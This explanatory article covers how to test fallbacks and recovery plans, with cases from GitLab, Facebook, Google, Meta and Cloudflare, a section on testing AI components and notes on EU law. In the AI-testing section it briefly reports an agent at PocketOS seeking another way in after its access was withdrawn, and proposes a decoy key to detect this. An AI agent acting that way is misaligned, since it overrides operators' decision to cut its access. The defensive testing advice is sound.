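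It is less clear how much practice people need. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell while they were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so if AI caused the fall, that much manual work did not prevent it. None of the three colonoscopy studies compared doctors who had different amounts of practice. The study of pilots gives a better idea of what to practise. The pilots could still fly by hand but lost track of where they were, so a practice session should take away the map as well as the autopilot. For office staff, that means using the original records, without the agent's summary, to work out what the agent has already done.

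## How is a fallback tested under the failure it is meant for?

People lose skills they don't practise, and unused equipment can break without anyone noticing until they test the fallback or need it. For example, a standby server's password may expire, or an update may stop the nightly backup from running.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Take a standby that breaks unnoticed λ times a year on average. Engineers test it every T years and immediately repair whatever they find. A fault can begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. The share of time for which the standby is broken is therefore approximately

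λ × T ÷ 2

If the standby breaks once in five years (λ = 0.2), yearly tests leave it broken 10% of the time and monthly tests 0.8%.

This assumes that every test reveals every fault. Safety engineers have long dealt with tests that don't, for instance on valves that close only in an emergency. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide the faults into those that a regular test can reveal and those that stay hidden until a complete overhaul. If the regular test reveals a share *c* of the faults and an overhaul every L years reveals the rest, the standby is broken for about

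c × λ × T ÷ 2 + (1 − c) × λ × L ÷ 2

The table uses λ = 0.2 and an overhaul every five years.

| Regular tests | Share of time broken |
|---|---|
| Yearly, revealing every fault | 10% |
| Monthly, revealing every fault | 0.8% |
| Monthly, revealing 70% | 15.6% |
| Daily, revealing 70% | 15.0% |
| Monthly, revealing 70%, plus a yearly test that reveals the rest | 3.6% |

One realistic test a year is better here than an easy test every day, because the easy test never finds the faults that cause most of the damage. Doing both works much better than doing either alone.

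The 70% figure is plausible for machinery. Valve Magazine (2017) gives it as typical for a test that only confirms that a valve can move all the way, and warns that it may be much lower if the valve must also shut tightly. A software team would have to estimate its own figure, for example by going through the faults it met in real emergencies and counting those its tests had missed.

The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the effect of faults that stay hidden for years. An exact calculation gives about 14% instead of 15.6%. The formula also assumes that faults arrive at a constant rate, that repairs take no time and that testing never breaks anything.

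The formula also leaves out common-cause failures and anything else that a test under normal conditions can't show. Lundteigen (2007) adds a separate term for failures that functional tests can't reveal, because a test differs from a real emergency in many ways.

### Six kinds of test

The table lists six tests, from the least realistic to the most.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
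|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan | Missing steps, old phone numbers, names of people who have left | Whether any of the steps work |
| Talking through an invented outage | Steps in the wrong order, confusion about who decides, teams that would wait for each other | Anything that nobody in the room knows |
| Restoring a copy | Empty or damaged backups, missing passwords, the time a restore takes | Whether the restored system can handle real traffic |
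| Blocking one dependency | Tools that need the blocked system, mistakes in error handling | The effect of several failures at once |
| Moving live traffic to the fallback | Too little capacity, empty caches, differences between the sites | Dependencies on the old site, which is still running |
| Shutting down a real site | Those dependencies, and problems with access, communication and staff | A failure that hits every site, or one that the organisers did not imagine |

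The early tests take little effort and can still find many problems. Atlassian, for example, learned how slow its recovery would be by discussing a complete outage for eight hours. But a discussion would not reveal that a backup was empty if everyone taking part believed it held the data.

### GitLab's missing backups

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to restart the copying of data from the main database to its standby. The procedure required an empty standby. The engineer deleted the data on the main server by mistake, and about 300 gigabytes had gone by the time they stopped the command a second or two later. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened when the team looked for a copy:

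- The standby was already empty, because engineers had wiped it earlier that evening.
- The storage for the daily backups was empty too. The backup program was an older version than the database and had been stopping with an error.
- The program had sent emails about those errors, but the mail server had rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.
- GitLab had not switched on its cloud supplier's disk snapshots for the database servers, because it assumed that the other backups were enough.

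GitLab had a recent copy of its database only by luck. About six hours before the deletion, an engineer had copied the live database to a test system to try out an unrelated idea. The latest automatic copy was almost 24 hours old. Restoring the newer copy took about 18 hours because the test system had slow, cheap disks. GitLab lost six hours of database changes, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' code was stored separately and survived.

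GitLab's daily backups did not work and nobody had tried to restore one, although the copies for the test system worked and engineers used them regularly. GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the restore procedure because nobody was responsible for it. Opening the backup storage would have shown that it was empty, and a full restore to a spare server would also have shown how many hours a recovery would take. The company afterwards planned automatic restore tests, hourly snapshots and a named owner for the safety of its data.

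### Error handling that nobody had run

A program that loses a dependency has to run its error-handling code, which it may hardly ever have run before. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied how often that code is at fault. They randomly sampled 198 serious user-reported failures in five widely used programs for storing and processing data across many machines. In 48 of these failures, all or most users lost access or data, although the programs were designed to survive the loss of a component.

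In 92% of those 48 catastrophic failures, the program had noticed a problem that need not have been fatal, and then handled it wrongly. In the other 150 failures, the figure was only 25%. Many of the mistakes were simple:

- In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the mistake was visible without any knowledge of the system. The code ignored the error, shut everything down in response to too wide a range of errors, or contained a note that a programmer still had to finish it. One such note remained in code that brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.
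- In another 23%, the code was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault.

Simple tests or reviews of the error handling could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures, though with only 48 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%. The sample comes from failure reports, which leave out the errors these programs handled correctly, so the 92% is not the chance that error-handling code will fail.

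Engineers can often find such faults with a small test system. Yuan and colleagues found that three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the 198 failures. But 77% required more than one event, usually in a particular order, so injecting faults at random may never produce the right combination. They recommend starting from each piece of error-handling code and working out a test that makes it run.

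The pattern is still common. Cloudflare traced both of its outages in late 2025 to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid.

### Facebook's traffic drains

Small tests can't show whether the remaining sites can serve everyone when one site is lost. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's system for moving all traffic out of a data centre, a procedure its engineers call a *drain*. They use the same procedure for tests and real emergencies.

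Each service has a list of tasks and the order in which they must happen. To drain the messaging service, Maelstrom first sends new sessions to other data centres. It waits until the number of existing sessions falls below a limit, then disconnects the rest so that users' devices reconnect elsewhere. Maelstrom moves most traffic in steps, because a sudden move could overload the data centres that receive it, and checks the health of those data centres after each step.

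Facebook's first data-centre drains covered only the web servers, took more than ten hours and caused repeated problems. By 2018, Facebook could drain all user traffic from any data centre in less than 40 minutes. It ran several drains a week, at both busy and quiet hours, and chose the data centre it had tested least recently.

Maelstrom had also helped with more than 100 real outages. In one, broken cables cut off over 85% of a data centre's capacity on the company's backbone network. Engineers moved most user traffic out in about 17 minutes and everything else within an hour and a half. In another, a configuration change crashed part of the search system in one data centre. It took two minutes to detect the problem, seven to drain the traffic, and 20 to find the cause. Veeraraghavan and colleagues estimate that the drain shortened the effect on users by about 60%. Their estimate leaves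 out the time to install a fix after the diagnosis, so the reduction was probably larger.

The drains revealed dependencies that engineers had missed when analysing logs. In one test, engineers returned web traffic to a data centre while a service it needed was still drained. Errors rose with the traffic and continued for more than five hours, until an operator restored the service.

Returning to normal operation can be harder than switching to the fallback. After a network failure, Facebook drained a storage system smoothly, but when engineers reconnected it, the system fetched the missed data at more than ten times its usual rate. This used up the network's capacity and disrupted other services. A test that ends once the fallback is working would miss this kind of fault.

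Draining a data centre moves user traffic elsewhere but leaves the data centre running, so a drill that only drains it can miss other sites' hidden dependencies on it. In its quarterly storm drills, Facebook therefore also disconnected the data centre from the network and stopped copying data to it, but even this did not prepare the company for its 2021 outage.

A drain is the wrong response to some faults. If users' requests are crashing the servers, sending those requests to another data centre will crash that one too, so Facebook makes the first step of a drain small and watches what happens.

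### Google's disaster exercises

According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* (Disaster Recovery Testing), Google has tested its people and procedures as well as its machines since 2006. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes an annual company-wide exercise that lasts several days. The organisers break live systems and keep experts and managers from helping.

One exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California. The organisers took down a data centre and disconnected the headquarters. Some teams had moved their services from the data centre to their own workstations, which were now cut off as well. The sign-in system failed in an unexpected way and locked most teams out of their computers.

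Offices elsewhere had to take over the emergency alerts, but redirecting them required a system that was down. A program for approving business decisions moved to another site without trouble, but it was useless there because all the approvers were at the disconnected headquarters and only they could change the list of approvers.

Drills also exposed faults in plans that had seemed sound. When Google first tested its emergency communications plan, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40, and during another call someone put the whole conference on hold. During a simulated loss of mains power at a data centre, staff needed a six-figure sum for diesel but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to pay with his own credit card.

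The exercises take up hundreds of people's time, and *Weathering the Unexpected* reports that they have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. The exercises also miss some problems. Network Computing quotes Google's Krishnan as saying that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

### Drills at Cloudflare and Meta

Cloudflare tried its new emergency access with small teams, then tested it in a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. A separate group practised writing updates for customers at the same time. Cloudflare says automatic checks keep the emergency routes working, while drills teach engineers to use them under pressure.

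Its post does not report how many of the 18 backup sign-in routes worked at the first attempt, how long people needed or what went wrong, so the drill is hard to assess. Few companies publish the results of their drills, and most accounts come from the companies themselves, which can leave out embarrassing failures.

A real incident is better evidence, even if the company itself reports it. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an undated incident at Meta. A new version of the scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs in a data centre, wrongly shut down jobs that were still running. One of these was the store that held the scheduler's own data, so the scheduler stopped too. Engineers could not reinstall the old version in the normal way because that required a working scheduler.

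Meta's engineers used BellJar, a system for testing recoveries that can also start a program without a scheduler, in what Meta calls a recovery container. They found where the scheduler had been running, started a copy of it there with the faulty code switched off, and let the copy restart everything else. They could then reverse the change normally and remove the temporary copy. Because Meta had released the change in stages, only one data centre was affected, and engineers had already moved its users off it.

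Meta missed this circular dependency even though it had tools for finding them. The rehearsed recovery still worked because it did not depend on anyone having predicted the fault. A team that can restart its most basic services from nothing can recover from many failures it did not foresee.

Meta now requires the team to do recovery drills. Its automatic tests had kept the tools working, but major outages were so rare that engineers hardly ever used them.

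### Testing an AI component

An AI model can fail while it keeps answering, so switching it off, the obvious test of its fallback, doesn't cover every failure. Shelby gives the example of a model that decides on credit applications and gradually gets worse because the firm has started attracting a different kind of customer.

A firm can test four different failures.

| Failure | How to create it | What to measure |
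|---|---|---|
| The model is gone | Block the supplier's address for a test group | Time until the fallback answers, and how good its answers are |
| The model is slow | Delay every answer | Whether the rest of the service still works |
| The model is confidently wrong | Replace some of its answers with mistakes | Time until the alarm, and the number of wrong answers by then |
| The model's credentials are withdrawn | Cancel an agent's access in the middle of a job | Whether the agent stops, and whether staff can tell what it has finished |

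The first test needs two versions, one for an outage and one for a withdrawn model. During an outage, the supplier returns a temporary error, and it is reasonable for the program to retry after a pause. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, retrying is pointless and the program should switch to the fallback at once. Engineers should run the test long enough to include a busy hour, and grade the fallback's answers by the same standard as the main model's.

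A slow model can do more damage than one that fails outright. If a service sends 50 requests a second to a model that answers in two seconds, about 100 requests are open at any time. If answers start taking 40 seconds, the number rises towards 2,000. A server with room for 500 open requests is full after ten seconds, and may then turn away customers who don't need the model. If the server stops waiting for the model after five seconds and uses the fallback, no more than 250 requests wait for the model at once. A test with delayed answers shows whether that time limit works and whether the fallback can handle the load.

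The hardest test to design is one in which the model gives wrong answers. These answers should be real mistakes from the firm's records, because invented nonsense is too easy to spot. They also need high confidence scores, since many systems send only low-confidence answers to a person. Engineers can run this test on copies of requests so that no customer receives a wrong answer.

The firm has to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure, as Shelby recommends. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases an hour, staff check 20 of them, and the agent normally gets 2% wrong. If the error rate rises to 10%, staff would expect to find two errors an hour, which could easily be chance. Over eight hours they would expect 16 instead of about three, so an alarm set at nine errors in that period would almost always detect the change and rarely go off by mistake. But by then the agent may have made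 800 errors. If the test shows that the checkers miss some of the planted mistakes, detection will take even longer.

To test a fallback for withdrawn credentials, engineers should cancel the agent's access partway through a task, for instance after it sends a payment but before it records the transaction. They should then ask the staff who would take over to work out which payments went through. The agent may also look for another way in, as the one at PocketOS did, so a tester can leave a harmless decoy key within its reach and check whether the agent uses it. The test should also confirm that the fallback doesn't rely on the cancelled credential.

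### When a live test is too dangerous

A realistic test can cause the outage it is meant to prepare for. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much loss the test prevents. In the earlier table, adding a thorough yearly test to the monthly ones reduced the share of time the standby was broken from 15.6% to 3.6%. If the main system fails once every two years and an outage without a working standby costs $2 million, the yearly test saves an average of $120,000 a year. If an accident during the test would cost $1 million, the test is worthwhile as long as the chance of an accident is below 12%.

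This comparison no longer helps if the accident could kill someone or cause irreversible damage. For example, engineers should not cut off a live ambulance dispatch system to see whether the backup works. They can replay recorded calls on a copy of the system, or move a few calls to the backup at a quiet hour while the main system stays ready to take them back.

Operators of industrial plants face the same problem with emergency valves, because closing one completely may require stopping the plant. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shutdown and restart carry their own risks. Operators therefore move the valve about 15% of the way, which is enough to see whether it is stuck, and run the full test less often. The small movement can't show whether the valve closes completely.

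A live test is too dangerous if engineers have no proven way to stop it. Before Google's engineers blocked access to a test database, they should have tried restoring access on a copy. A live test is also unwise when the system is already short of capacity, for example during maintenance.

Google lets teams declare a failure in advance, but not a pass, when everyone knows their service would fail the test. The service is then spared an outage that would teach nothing new. Before each exercise, engineers from several teams review the tests and the plans for reversing them. A central team monitors all the tests and intervenes when something goes wrong.

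### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their continuity and recovery plans. Under Article 11, they must do this at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to systems that support critical functions. Except at the smallest firms, the tests must include switching between the main and backup systems. Under Article 12, a firm that restores backups with its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the original ones. Shelby notes that an AI system that supports a financial service falls under the same testing rules as other technology.

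The EU's AI Act requires less. Under Article 15, "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article sets no interval for testing them.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had provisionally agreed to postpone them when Shelby wrote in July 2026, and the National Law Review reported later that month that the postponement was in force. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

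A bank that uses AI to assess loans already has to test its recovery plans under DORA, over a year before Article 15 applies to the model. If it tests only once a year, the minimum DORA allows, a standby that breaks once in five years will be broken about 10% of the time, even if each test reveals every fault.
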